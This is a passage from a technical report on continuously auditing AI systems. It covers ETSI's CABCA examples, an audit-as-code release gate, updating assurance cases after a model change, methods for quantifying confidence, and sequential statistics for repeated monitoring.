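That status is weaker than it looks. ACME's requirement allows no readable personal data, but its limit allows one flagged item in every 200. ACME scans weekly but reports only a monthly figure, so an average of 0.3% could hide a final week at 0.9% after three equally busy weeks at 0.1%. The scanner can also miss leaks or raise false alarms. If it missed half the leaks and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.6% and the assistant would fail. Even with a perfect scanner, the fewer items ACME scans, the less firmly a result of 0.3% supports the claim that the true rate is within the 0.5% limit.

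The phone company could not use this metric unchanged. The company claims that its assistant discloses a person's data only to that person, but a scanner can recognise a phone number without identifying its owner. If the assistant correctly read a customer's own number back to her, the scanner would count that as a leak.

### Triggers, checks and follow-up

Each assessment cycle begins with a trigger. Proactive triggers are planned, such as a calendar date or a new release. Reactive triggers respond to events, such as data drift, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Software then gathers evidence from logs, model files and data samples and calculates the metrics. It compares the results with the limits in the configuration file and produces a report that maps each result to its requirement. If a result breaches its limit, the status changes, the provider fixes the problem, and the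 next cycle shows whether the fix worked.

ETSI's second example follows this loop through a failure. ACME Retail Analytics predicts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop, which uses the predictions to decide how much to stock. The model was trained on past sales, so a new trend or a competitor's campaign could make its forecasts wrong and leave the shop with too much stock or too little. ACME takes its requirement to detect and address significant drift from the AI Act's articles on risk management and on accuracy and robustness. Its software checks for drift every day and after each release.

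The metric is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the data the model learned from with the data it now receives. For each input, the software sorts the values into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

where qᵢ is group i's share of the training data and pᵢ is its share of the live data. Identical distributions give zero. If half of the orders in the training data came from phones and half from computers, and 75% now come from phones, the index is 0.25 × ln(1.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.5), or 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the data are stable, and one above 0.25 means major drift. ACME set its limit at 0.20, so that an alert comes before the drift counts as major.

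ACME's report for 1–7 August 2025 records an index of 0.27 and three consecutive days above the limit. It marks the forecaster "non-conformant (temporary)" and includes a corrective plan, due on 15 August, to retrain the model on recent data and update how the software rescales its inputs. The example does not specify whether the shop should keep using the forecasts until then.

The next cycle would be a poor test of this repair. Retraining on recent data replaces the old data that PSI compares with the live data, so PSI would probably fall even if the forecasts got no better. ACME can test the repair more directly by comparing each forecast with the real sales figures, which arrive soon afterward. PSI is useful as an earlier warning, but it measures changes in the inputs, and ACME's requirement comes partly from an article about accuracy.

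ETSI (2026) announced the specification as a framework for detecting failures in real time, but its two examples use weekly and daily checks. That may be fast enough if the triggers cover the changes that matter. Paul and Nandy studied a real advisory chatbot that looks up answers in 84,000 documents. The company rebuilt this collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the system, and the share of answers with made-up content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The model had not changed, so a trigger tied only to new model versions would have missed the problem. Paul and Nandy's software compared a fingerprint of the documents with the one from the last assessment and caught the first rebuild.

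### Who does what

ETSI divides the work among three roles. The auditee, usually the provider, chooses the scope, translates the requirements into metrics, runs the measurements and reviews the results. The auditing party judges the evidence against the agreed criteria. A third entity tells stakeholders whether the system conforms. Each system also has a named risk owner with the authority to allocate resources and accept risks. At ACME Support Solutions, the compliance department is responsible for the requirement, the quality engineers for the metric and the machine-learning operations team for the scan.

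One organisation can hold all three roles. In self-assessment, the provider audits itself and issues its own statement of conformity. This matches the lowest of the three arrangements in Knoblauch's ranking. ETSI calls independence a fundamental requirement and relies on defined roles, objective evidence and open reporting to protect it, but defined roles offer little protection when one company fills them all.

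In third-party assessment, an outside body receives the results and decides for itself whether the system conforms. A certification body can also use the evidence to grant or withdraw a certificate. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a short paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes how software could pass evidence to outside auditors through a single interface. This would spare auditors much of the work of collecting data, but they would still depend on evidence from the provider's own system, the same weakness that Lins and colleagues found in cloud certification.

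### How the steps differ from a traditional audit

ETSI compares CABCA with a management system audit under the 2018 edition of ISO 19011. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) has since replaced that edition. It expands the guidance on remote auditing but keeps the same basic sequence of steps, so the comparison still holds.

| Step | Traditional audit under ISO 19011 | CABCA |
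|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Auditors identify them once for each audit | The provider maintains them as a standing task |
| Planning | Auditors assess risks and plan their work | The provider also sets metrics and limits and configures the software |
| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents during a set period | Software collects data from the system, on a schedule and after set events |
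| Findings | Auditors weigh the evidence against the criteria | Software compares results with limits |
| Reporting | Auditors issue a report at the end | Software issues a report and updates the status every cycle |
| Follow-up | Auditors separately check that repairs worked | The next round of measurement checks the repairs |

ISO 19011 is for auditing how an organisation manages its work, while CABCA measures an AI system directly. An auditor might learn from an interview that ACME's agents send draft replies without reading them, which a scan for personal data would not detect.

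CABCA also requires people to make most judgements earlier than in an ISO audit. An ISO auditor can decide what a surprising piece of evidence means after seeing it, whereas CABCA's software applies the metrics and limits that people chose in advance. This makes the results more consistent, but a poor choice of metric affects every later report until someone notices.

### Audit rules as executable code

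ETSI describes what the software should do but does not supply it. In *Audit-as-code*, Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) built a prototype of one part of the cycle, the automated comparison. They write the audit rules in a policy file, and a program, which they call a gate, applies the rules whenever developers propose a change. The developers submit evidence in a fixed format on matters such as the model's data, versions and test results. The gate returns "pass", "warn" or "block" and lists the smallest repairs that would change the result. It acts at release, whereas CABCA also continues to collect evidence while the system is in use.

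The gate calculates two scores between 0 and 1. Traceability measures how well an auditor could reconstruct what produced an output, and explainability measures how faithful, stable and useful the system's explanations are. Riskier systems need higher scores. For example, a moderate-risk system needs 0.60 on both, and a high-risk one needs 0.70. Some findings block a release regardless of the scores, including a serious leak of personal data, a fairness gap between groups of more than 0.10, and a residual risk above 0.25 after testers have tried to make the system misbehave.

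Muhammad and colleagues first ran the gate on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, of which 409 passed. The most common problem was missing evidence, in 267 scenarios, followed by an excessive fairness gap, in 166. They then tested five real models. The models for predicting income, forecasting electricity use and recognising images passed. A model for detecting toxic comments failed because its fairness gap was 0.12, and the language model Llama-3 failed because it leaked personal data and had a residual risk of 0.30. They report that both passed after targeted repairs, which cut the fairness gap to 0.08 and the residual risk to 0.20.

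By their own rules, however, Llama-3 should still have failed, because it scored 0.67 for explainability and the minimum for its high-risk tier is 0.70. Filters against leaks would not have changed that.

They also compared the gate with simpler methods. A check that only asked whether the right documents existed had a false-pass rate of 41%, so it let through many scenarios with a blocking problem. The gate had no false passes and was 100% accurate, but these scores were guaranteed because the researchers used the gate's own decisions as the correct answers and its blocking rules as the definition of unsafe. The comparison does show that a system can have complete paperwork and still have a serious failure, although how often this happened depends on how they generated the scenarios.

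The prototype also shows how a reasonable-sounding metric can mislead. Muhammad and colleagues give each system a "readiness" score that combines its risk with the lower of its two other scores. Because higher risk raises this score, the two models that the gate blocked scored 0.73 and 0.74, while the three that passed scored between 0.61 and 0.65. The readiness score cannot override a block, but it helps determine how widely a company may release a system that has passed. If two systems that passed had equal evidence, the riskier one would get the wider release.

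Muhammad and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They tested whether the gate applies its rules consistently and found that its decisions stayed the same in 94% of cases when they slightly altered the weights and scores. They did not follow any system after release, so we don't know whether the ones that pass cause less harm.

### What translation into metrics loses

The hardest part of the cycle is turning a legal requirement into a number. The AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness without defining them. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), written when the Act was still a proposal, called for translating the Act's vague concepts into verifiable criteria. In 2024, Waltersdorfer and colleagues still found no clear standards, requirements or tools for continuous AI auditing. ETSI has since supplied a method, but it leaves the provider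 to choose a limit until harmonised standards offer one.

Some requirements have no good metric. The Act requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, but a chatbot's advice has no single outcome to compare between groups, and bias may lie in its tone. Paul and Nandy chose eight measurable features of a reply, such as its reading level, the number of direct instructions and the balance between words of caution and words of opportunity. They sent the advisory chatbot 500 requests that varied only in what they implied about the user, such as age or income. Three of the eight features differed significantly. The test is useful, but Paul and Nandy acknowledge that it will miss any bias that does not affect these features.

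ETSI's rules can exclude requirements that are hard to measure. A source document qualifies only if someone can derive metrics from it and check compliance with it continuously, and any risk the provider decides to accept is left out of the assessment. ETSI also assumes, without giving evidence, that the chosen standards, regulations and ethical guidelines can be translated into metrics for any type of AI system. Effective human oversight, for example, is difficult to measure. Software can count how many drafts a human agent approves, but the count does not show whether the agent thought about them. Unless a human auditor examines such requirements separately, "conformant" covers less than most readers would assume.

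A second problem is that the provider usually chooses the limit and has an interest in passing. Paul and Nandy try to constrain that choice with a formula for the lowest acceptable score on a robustness test:

minimum = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or standard, the baseline is the score the provider claimed in its technical documents, and the tolerance is the largest drop the provider has declared acceptable. If the floor is 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.03, a provider that claimed 0.95 must score at least 0.92, and one that claimed 0.85 must score at least 0.82. The formula makes the choice visible. However, a provider can lower its required score, down to the floor, by claiming less.

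Engineers can also fit a system to its metric, a risk McGregor and Hostetler raised about repeated tests. ACME's engineers might adjust a filter until the scanner stopped finding phone numbers, but the model might then write the numbers out in words, which the scanner would miss. Even without such tuning, a system can do well on one measure and badly on a closely related one. Paul and Nandy tested a marketing-text generator whose safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of technically true but misleading claims.

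ETSI has some safeguards against these problems. Providers must justify each limit by the system's intended use, setting and risk class, and must be able to trace every result back to the original requirement. They must identify the sources of uncertainty in a measurement, including any AI in the measuring tool, and revise their metrics based on the results. An outside auditor, if there is one, can also check the scope and the metrics.

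These rules make a bad choice easier to find, but they do not prevent it. ETSI's own example, ACME's support assistant, falls short of them. The published file does not estimate how often the name-finding model makes mistakes. False alarms are a reason to set the limit above zero, but they do not explain why it should be 0.5% rather than 0.1%. ETSI also does not require the hidden test data that McGregor and Hostetler proposed.

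There is some evidence that translation can work despite these losses. Paul and Nandy wrote 43 automated checks based on the AI Act and compared them with manual expert audits of the advisory chatbot and the marketing-text generator. The checks found the same 12 problems as the experts. For the chatbot, the audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software flagged. However, Paul and Nandy tested only two systems, and they judged problems by their own reading of the law, which courts and regulators may not share.

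## How is an assurance case kept valid when the system changes?

An assurance case stays valid after a system change if someone traces the change to the parts of the argument it affects and replaces any evidence that no longer holds. Safety engineers call a case maintained this way a dynamic assurance case. For example, the phone company would need to update its case this way when it adopts a new version of the language model behind its support assistant.

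### The case as a tree

The company's promise about personal data is the top claim of its case, supported by smaller claims about the account tool, the help pages and the filter. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that links what we know or assume to the claim. The company's argument is that another customer's data can enter a reply only through the account tool or the help pages, and that the filter screens every reply before it goes out. Each part of the case has its own evidence.

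- Claim 1 (the account tool opens only the logged-in customer's record): a test in which staff tried to force it to open other records.
- Claim 2 (the help pages contain no customer data): a scan of every page.
- Claim 3 (the filter catches personal details that slip through): a test in which staff planted such details in the model's replies.
- Assumption (the model has not learned any customer data, because the supplier has never trained it on the company's conversations): a clause in the contract.

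The auditor's leak tests in March, which tried the whole assistant, support the top claim directly.

The assumption is easy to overlook because it concerns something outside the company. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call such conditions "sideclaims" and write them next to the argument they support, because these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

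### One model change, claim by claim

In June the company replaces the old model with a new version. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues for sorting the parts of an assurance case after a change. The method follows links between the system's design and the case, and marks each part "reuse", "recheck" or "revise".

Srivastava's R-BED, an untested method that ties evidence to the components it depends on, also accounts for how much the evidence depends on the changed part and how big the change is. A major change voids evidence that depends critically on the changed part, requires a repeat of the test if the part is merely relevant, and requires a review of the evidence if the part is peripheral. A minor change has an effect one step milder, and a patch two steps milder.

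If the company treats the new model as a major change, its evidence fares as follows.

| Evidence | Supports | Dependence on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced attempts to open other customers' records | Claim 1 | None, because the server checks the login whatever the model requests | Survives |
| Scan of the help pages | Claim 2 | None | Survives |
| Contract clause on training data | Assumption | Peripheral, because the clause may cover all versions | Needs review |
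| Filter test with planted details | Claim 3 | Relevant, because the new model may word details differently | Must be repeated |
| Leak tests on the whole assistant | Top claim | Critical | Void |

Under Srivastava's rules, a claim whose evidence is void becomes "unresolved". Evidence awaiting a repeat test can support the system's current use until a deadline, but it cannot justify giving the assistant new powers, such as issuing refunds. The rules are stricter for irreversible harm, such as showing one customer's account to another. While a claim about such harm is unresolved, a company may not fully deploy the system, but it may run a limited pilot if a tested control outside the model prevents the harm. The server's login check could be that control for leaks through the account tool.

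The company can avoid this gap by testing the new model before switching to it, but only if the company, not its supplier, decides when to switch.

Whether a test result stays valid after a system change depends heavily on which dependencies someone listed for it, as Srivastava's example shows. An imaginary refund agent has a server-side check that rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model requests. In 60 forced attempts, no excessive refund goes through, which puts the failure rate below 6%. The record lists the model as a critical dependency of this test, so a major model update voids the result. But the test forced the requests directly and the check sits outside the model, so a new model should make little difference. Srivastava calls the listed dependencies illustrative assumptions. A real company could waste a lot of work by listing dependencies this cautiously, or miss a leak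 by listing them carelessly.

The rules also don't count many small patches that add up to a large change, so Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on such patches.

Once the company knows which evidence it has lost, it can look for the cheapest way to replace it. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as choosing the cheapest set of evidence that covers every claim a software change affects. For example, one long test of the whole assistant might cost less than separate tests of the filter and the model. The method starts from a list of the evidence that still applies, so it can't correct a mistake in the table above.

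### Software that updates the case

Assurance cases maintained by hand tend to fall behind the system. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) cite a survey which found that manual maintenance is costly and error-prone, and that change impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic. They automated part of the work for a hypothetical robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one.

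The researchers modelled the robot mathematically and wrote down properties to check, such as the probability that it enters a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves the property file, a program works through every state the model can reach and calculates the results. The software then regenerates the matching part of the assurance case, with one claim for each property and the result as its evidence. Engineers no longer have to copy results by hand, which can introduce errors.

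However, the software monitors only the properties file, so if an engineer changed just the robot model, the old argument would apparently stay in place until someone saved the properties file again.

A proof also supports only the exact formula the program checked. One property in the study is supposed to guarantee that the robot always switches to its cautious mode when radiation reaches the warning level. But the formula requires only that the robot be in that mode at some point during at least one warning, so a robot that switched for one warning and ignored the next would pass. Automatically regenerating the argument would repeat this mistake each time.

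Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage. In the stages they plan, software would track a confidence score for each claim while the robot works and reopen the claim if the score fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. After an update, the software would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would decide what to recheck first based on cost and importance for safety.

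Few properties of a language model can be proved, so other proposals build the case from test results. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) puts the case inside the release pipeline, the automated steps that take software from its developers to its users. Each safety claim becomes a machine-readable record containing the property, the measurement and its value, the test conditions, and a fingerprint of the exact file or model tested. The software uses rules to calculate how the values change when developers combine components. A gate blocks any release that breaks the organisation's policy, as in the prototype by Muhammad and colleagues. After a change, the software rechecks only the parts that depend on what changed.

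Zhao illustrates the rules with a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. A collection of 8,000 documents is 95% accurate, and the developers add 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The software works out the new accuracy without another test:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

The average is correct for the whole collection but may overstate accuracy for users who ask disproportionately about the new documents. If half of their questions concern those documents, the material behind the answers is only 87.5% accurate. Zhao's suggested estimate for two voting models, the lower of their robustness scores, is meant to be conservative but can also be too high. For scores of 0.8 and 0.6 it gives 0.6, but if the pair is right only when both models are, and they fail on different inputs, the score could be as low as 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. Each combination rule is therefore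 an assumption that needs its own evidence.

In the same example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5% after release, which exceeds the 3% limit and triggers an alert to the engineers. Because the rate is also above 4%, the pipeline restores the previous version. Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had begun asking about topics that the documents covered poorly. The previous version would probably have the same gap, so restoring it may not help. Zhao doesn't expect to automate everything and proposes that experts sign off on properties that are hard to measure.

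DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and sells assurance services, proposes a looser connection in *AssuranceOps*. Each relevant event, such as a retrained model or a detected fault, would prompt a review of the case. The pipeline supplies test and monitoring results, and developers use the case to see what the system must be able to do. For a self-steering ship, a claim about navigating in fog would depend on both the vision model and the navigation system, so retraining the vision model would mean reviewing that claim again. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a similar link for automated cars, in which engineers attach "safety performance indicators" to claims to monitor whether the claims still hold.

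DNV expects this to save companies from costly recertification, because they would reassess only the affected modules. However, DNV also holds that a system's behaviour results from interactions among all its parts. A new vision model might pass its own tests and still produce errors that the navigation system handles badly. So a company that retests only the changed module also needs evidence that the modules work together.

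### Arguments that the new version is no worse

A company that can't show that a new version is safe may argue instead that it is no worse than the old one. Lee and colleagues find that many evaluations of AI systems use this reasoning because there is often no settled right answer to test against. They note that the older system may never have been certified. Small declines can also add up. If each version of the assistant is allowed to leak 10% more often than the last, the rate can more than double after eight versions. Comparing each new version with one fixed reference version would catch this.

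Such an argument can also let a company reuse some of its old evidence. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied software replaced by a version thought to be better. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer. In their example, assessors are 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one of every 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The calculation takes the worst case that fits these beliefs and the driving record, which gives a lower bound on the assessors' confidence that the car's summer failure rate is below one in 1,000.

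After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 0.844 if they ignore the winter record. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. In this example, 1,000 old scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 new ones. The phone company couldn't apply this ratio to its new model, because the car's software stayed the same and the researchers left software updates to future work.

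Believing that a new version is safer can add surprisingly little to the case for it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many miles without a death would justify 95% confidence that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The old version needs 69 million miles and the new version needs 170 million, even though the old one has already driven its 69 million and the assessors are 80% confident that the new one is safer. The new version needs more because the assessors had separate reasons to think the old version's engineers had met their safety goal, but for the new one they have only the belief that it is an improvement, which leaves a 20% chance that it isn't. They could count all the old miles toward the new version only if they were certain it was an improvement.

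The phone company would struggle to get close to certainty, because a new language model can correct old mistakes but also make new ones, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-4 on the medical exam.

### Putting a number on the argument

After sorting evidence into "survives" and "void", the company still has to work out how much confidence to have in the top claim. Several methods try to calculate this by starting with a judgement about each piece of evidence and working upward through the tree. Most of the inputs are expert opinions, whereas a failure rate can be estimated from operating data.

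In a Bayesian network, every claim and assumption is a node with a probability of being true. A table or formula at each node gives that probability for every combination of states of the nodes it depends on. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a version by Hobbs and Lloyd in which an expert decides, at each step, whether a claim needs all of its supports or just one, how much each support matters, and how much doubt remains regardless of the supports.

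Suppose the phone company used the same detector of personal details to scan its help pages and to run its filter. Its experts are 95% confident that the detector is sound, meaning that it recognises such details however people write them. They give claim 1, about the account tool, a probability of 0.98. The other two claims depend on the detector. Claim 2, about the help pages, has a probability of 0.98 if the detector is sound and 0.60 if it isn't. For claim 3, about the filter, the corresponding probabilities are 0.90 and 0.20.

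If the model has no customer data of its own, the top claim can be false only if the filter fails and the account tool or the help pages also fail. The probability of this is

- with a sound detector: (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.98 × 0.98) = 0.004
- with a flawed detector: (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.98 × 0.60) = 0.330

The total doubt is 0.95 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 0.330 = 0.02, so the company's confidence in the top claim is 0.98.

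The new model turns out to write some phone numbers as words, and another company reports, without much detail, that the same detector missed a number written that way. The phone company's experts think they would see such a report with probability 0.02 if the detector were sound and 0.25 if it were flawed. Bayes' rule gives their new confidence in the detector:

(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.25) = 0.60

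The total doubt becomes 0.60 × 0.004 + 0.40 × 0.330 = 0.13, and confidence in the top claim falls from 0.98 to 0.87. At a threshold of 0.95, the company would have to reopen the claim. The drop is this large because one weak assumption affects both the help pages and the filter meant to catch their leaks.

In Dempster–Shafer theory, an assessor divides a total of 1 among belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty. This suits a changing system well because lost evidence can be recorded separately from evidence against a claim. When the new model voids the leak tests, the belief they supplied moves to uncertainty, since nobody has found a leak. Finding one would move it to disbelief. Srivastava's statuses "unresolved" and "refuted" make the same distinction, which a single probability cannot show.

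The theory also combines evidence from several sources. If two independent tests each give a claim a belief of 0.6 and leave 0.4 uncertain, the combined belief is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This figure is too high if the tests share a flaw, for example if both rely on the same faulty detector.

In another approach, assessors list the reasons a claim might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters, and look for evidence that rules out each one. Confidence grows as they rule out defeaters and falls when a change to the system brings one back. The phone company's new model, for example, would bring back the concern that the filter misses unusual wording. Counting the remaining defeaters is a crude measure of confidence, though, because a trivial one counts as much as a serious one.

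Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require assessors to answer every doubt, or show that the risk it leaves is negligible, before they calculate any probability. Their earlier method then treated a claim as true only if all the claims beneath it were true. If the confidence in those claims is c₁ to cₙ, the method multiplied them, or subtracted all the doubts from 1:

- product: c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

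Multiplying the confidence in each claim is suitable when the claims are independent, and adding up the doubts works even when they aren't. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because the resulting confidence always falls from one level of the tree to the next one up and hardly reflects the structure of the argument. Their new method takes into account how the smaller claims work together. For example, testing and code analysis can each rule out problems that the other misses, so confidence in the claim above them can be higher than in either one alone.

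### How far to trust the numbers

Different methods can give very different answers for the same case. The results below come from applying them to the phone company's three claims, using the same expert judgements.

| Calculation | Before the report about the detector | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network with the shared detector | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Same network, treating the three claims as independent | 0.99 | 0.93 |
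| Product of the three claims | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Sum of doubts | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The last two figures in each column are cautious lower limits, so they don't contradict the network. But a company with a threshold of 0.95 would have to know which calculation its threshold was meant for, because under the product rule the assistant would never have gone into service.

The network's final figure also depends on guesses. Nobody has data on the probability that the filter works when the detector is flawed. If the experts had put it at 0.50 instead of 0.20, the final figure would have been 0.92 instead of 0.87.

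Graydon and Holloway of NASA made the best-known case against these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined twelve techniques, most based on Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no example suitable for a fair test. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) overstates this finding by reporting that all the methods failed.

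A common fault was that strong evidence for some hazards could hide missing evidence for another. If a calculation averages the evidence for 21 hazards and 20 of them have perfect scores, a hazard with no evidence lowers the result only to 0.95. Under accepted safety practice, engineers would investigate that hazard. Some results also depended on how engineers divided up the hazards. The product rule has the same problem. Splitting a claim with a confidence of 0.95 into five claims of 0.95 each lowers the result to 0.77, even though the system has not changed.

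Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any technique worked in practice. In the one experiment they describe, 31 master's students judged steps in an argument on a five-point scale, and some judged the same steps again. Those students' repeated judgements typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much, which is encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same students to tune the technique. In a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 expected another technique to make assessments more accurate, but they had no data on its accuracy.

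Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids the NASA counterexamples and that assessors should use numbers only after finding the argument logically sound. A hazard without evidence would then fail the logical check before anyone could average it away. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and managers trusted precise risk figures over their engineers' concerns before the space shuttle Challenger was lost. Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers mainly for comparing costs and finding weak points in an argument. Their reply reasonably answers the known counterexamples, but nobody has yet shown that systems with higher calculated confidence fail less often.

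Most practitioners remain unconvinced by numerical methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom spoke well of these methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates.

Effort is another obstacle, especially when a case needs frequent updates. Diemert and Weber estimated that assessing an argument with about 350 parts would take 14 hours with a Bayesian network, 26 hours with a Dempster–Shafer method, and 13 hours with their own method, Certus, which uses named levels of belief such as "low" and "certain". They calculated these times rather than measuring them, assuming five minutes for each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. They left out the time needed to repeat tests and assumed that users would accept a tool's default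 settings in four steps out of five. For the Bayesian network, those defaults give every support equal weight, which means that much of the time saved comes from not asking how much each piece of evidence matters.

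## How can confidence be measured when results are checked again and again?

An organisation can check an AI system as often as it likes and still know how much confidence its results justify, provided it uses statistics designed for repeated checks. Ordinary statistical tests and confidence intervals assume a single check of an amount of data fixed in advance. ETSI's sample report of a passing result lacks the information needed to judge confidence even for a single check. ACME's support assistant passed with a 0.3% rate of detected personal data against a limit of 0.5%, but the report omits how many items the scanner checked and how far the true rate could lie from 0.3%. ETSI recommends that providers quantify this uncertainty but does not require it.

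### What a 0.3% leak rate supports

Suppose the scanner checked 1,000 outputs and flagged three. A worse assistant could have produced the same result by luck. Even with a true leak rate of 0.77%, about one in 20 samples of that size would contain three leaks or fewer. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is therefore 0.77%, well above the limit, so ACME could not justify a pass. If the scanner had checked 10,000 outputs and flagged 30, the observed rate would still be 0.3%, but the upper bound would fall to 0.41%, which is within the limit, so ACME could justify a pass.

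Both bounds assume a perfect scanner. If the scanner finds only half of the leaks, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, and scanning more outputs only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. With 30 flags in 10,000 outputs, the upper bound on the true rate would then be 0.81%. False alarms inflate the measured rate. A scanner that wrongly flags three in every 1,000 clean outputs would give a reading of 0.3% for an assistant that never leaked.

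ACME can measure the scanner's detection rate by planting personal data in 100 outputs and counting how many the scanner flags. If it flags 90, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is about 84%. Dividing the 0.41% by 0.84 gives an upper bound of 0.49% on the true leak rate, which is barely within the limit. ACME can claim only 90% confidence in that figure because it combines two bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong.

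### Why weekly tests go wrong

ACME repeats its scan every week, which creates another problem. Imagine that the assistant leaks at exactly the permitted 0.5%, so any alarm would be a mistake, and that ACME tests a fresh sample each week with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

ACME can expect two or three false alarms a year, and staff who keep investigating them may stop taking alarms seriously. With daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 99% within 90 days.

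Repetition can also help an unsafe system pass. If a test wrongly clears an unsafe assistant 5% of the time, a provider that repeats the test until the assistant passes has a better than even chance of succeeding by the fourteenth attempt. An outsider who sees only the last result would have no reason to doubt it.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% equally among the tests, which gives each about 0.1% if there are 52 a year. This works only if ACME knows in advance how many tests it will run. If monitoring has no end date, ACME can give test number t a share of 0.05 ÷ [t(t + 1)], because these shares never add up to more than 0.05. The first test gets 2.5% and the fifty-second gets 0.002%, so later tests need far stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

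### Evidence that stays valid at every look

A *confidence sequence* is a better tool for this. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of cases at one planned look. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one after each observation, with a stronger guarantee for the true value θ:

P(θ lies in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 0.95

The guarantee still holds if someone checks the results after every output, stops when the interval is narrow enough, or continues past the planned date. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026), a study of models that predict mortgage behaviour, used simulations to compare a confidence sequence with intervals based on the shrinking shares above. After 240 checks, the confidence sequence was 27% to 34% narrower.

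The matching tool for tests is the *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1, and if the hypothesis is true its expected value is at most 1 whenever someone decides to stop. For the products used here, the guarantee comes from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If Mₜ is the value of the product after t observations and the hypothesis is true, then

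P(Mₜ ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Likewise, a gambler who starts with one euro in a fair casino has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 euros, no matter how long she plays.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, built their monitoring method on this idea. For the support assistant, let x be 1 if an output leaks personal data and 0 if it doesn't, and let θ be the highest leak rate allowed. Before each output, the monitor chooses a bet λ between 0 and 1/θ. It then multiplies its running total by one new factor:

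Mₜ = [1 + λ₁(x₁ − θ)] × [1 + λ₂(x₂ − θ)] × … × [1 + λₜ(xₜ − θ)]

If the true leak rate is at most θ, each factor averages 1 or less, so no betting strategy can be expected to increase the total. A growing total is therefore evidence that the rate is above θ.

With a limit of 0.5% and a constant bet of 3, a clean output multiplies the total by 1 − 3 × 0.005 = 0.985, and a leak multiplies it by 1 + 3 × 0.995 = 3.985. Five leaks in the first 250 outputs bring the total to 3.985⁵ × 0.985²⁴⁵, or about 25, which raises an alarm. Five leaks in the first 1,000 outputs match the limit exactly and bring the total to 0.0003.

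The protection against false alarms holds for any bet chosen before the output appears, but the chance of catching a real problem depends on the bet. A bet of 3 suits a leak rate of about 2%. An assistant that leaked at 0.6%, slightly above the limit, would have less than a 10% chance of ever setting off this alarm, because the clean outputs would shrink the total faster than the leaks increased it. Timans and colleagues instead adjust the bet as results arrive, raising it as the average of past results rises above the limit and setting it to zero while the average is below. They prove that the test will eventually detect a violation if it continues.

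### Testing for danger and testing for safety

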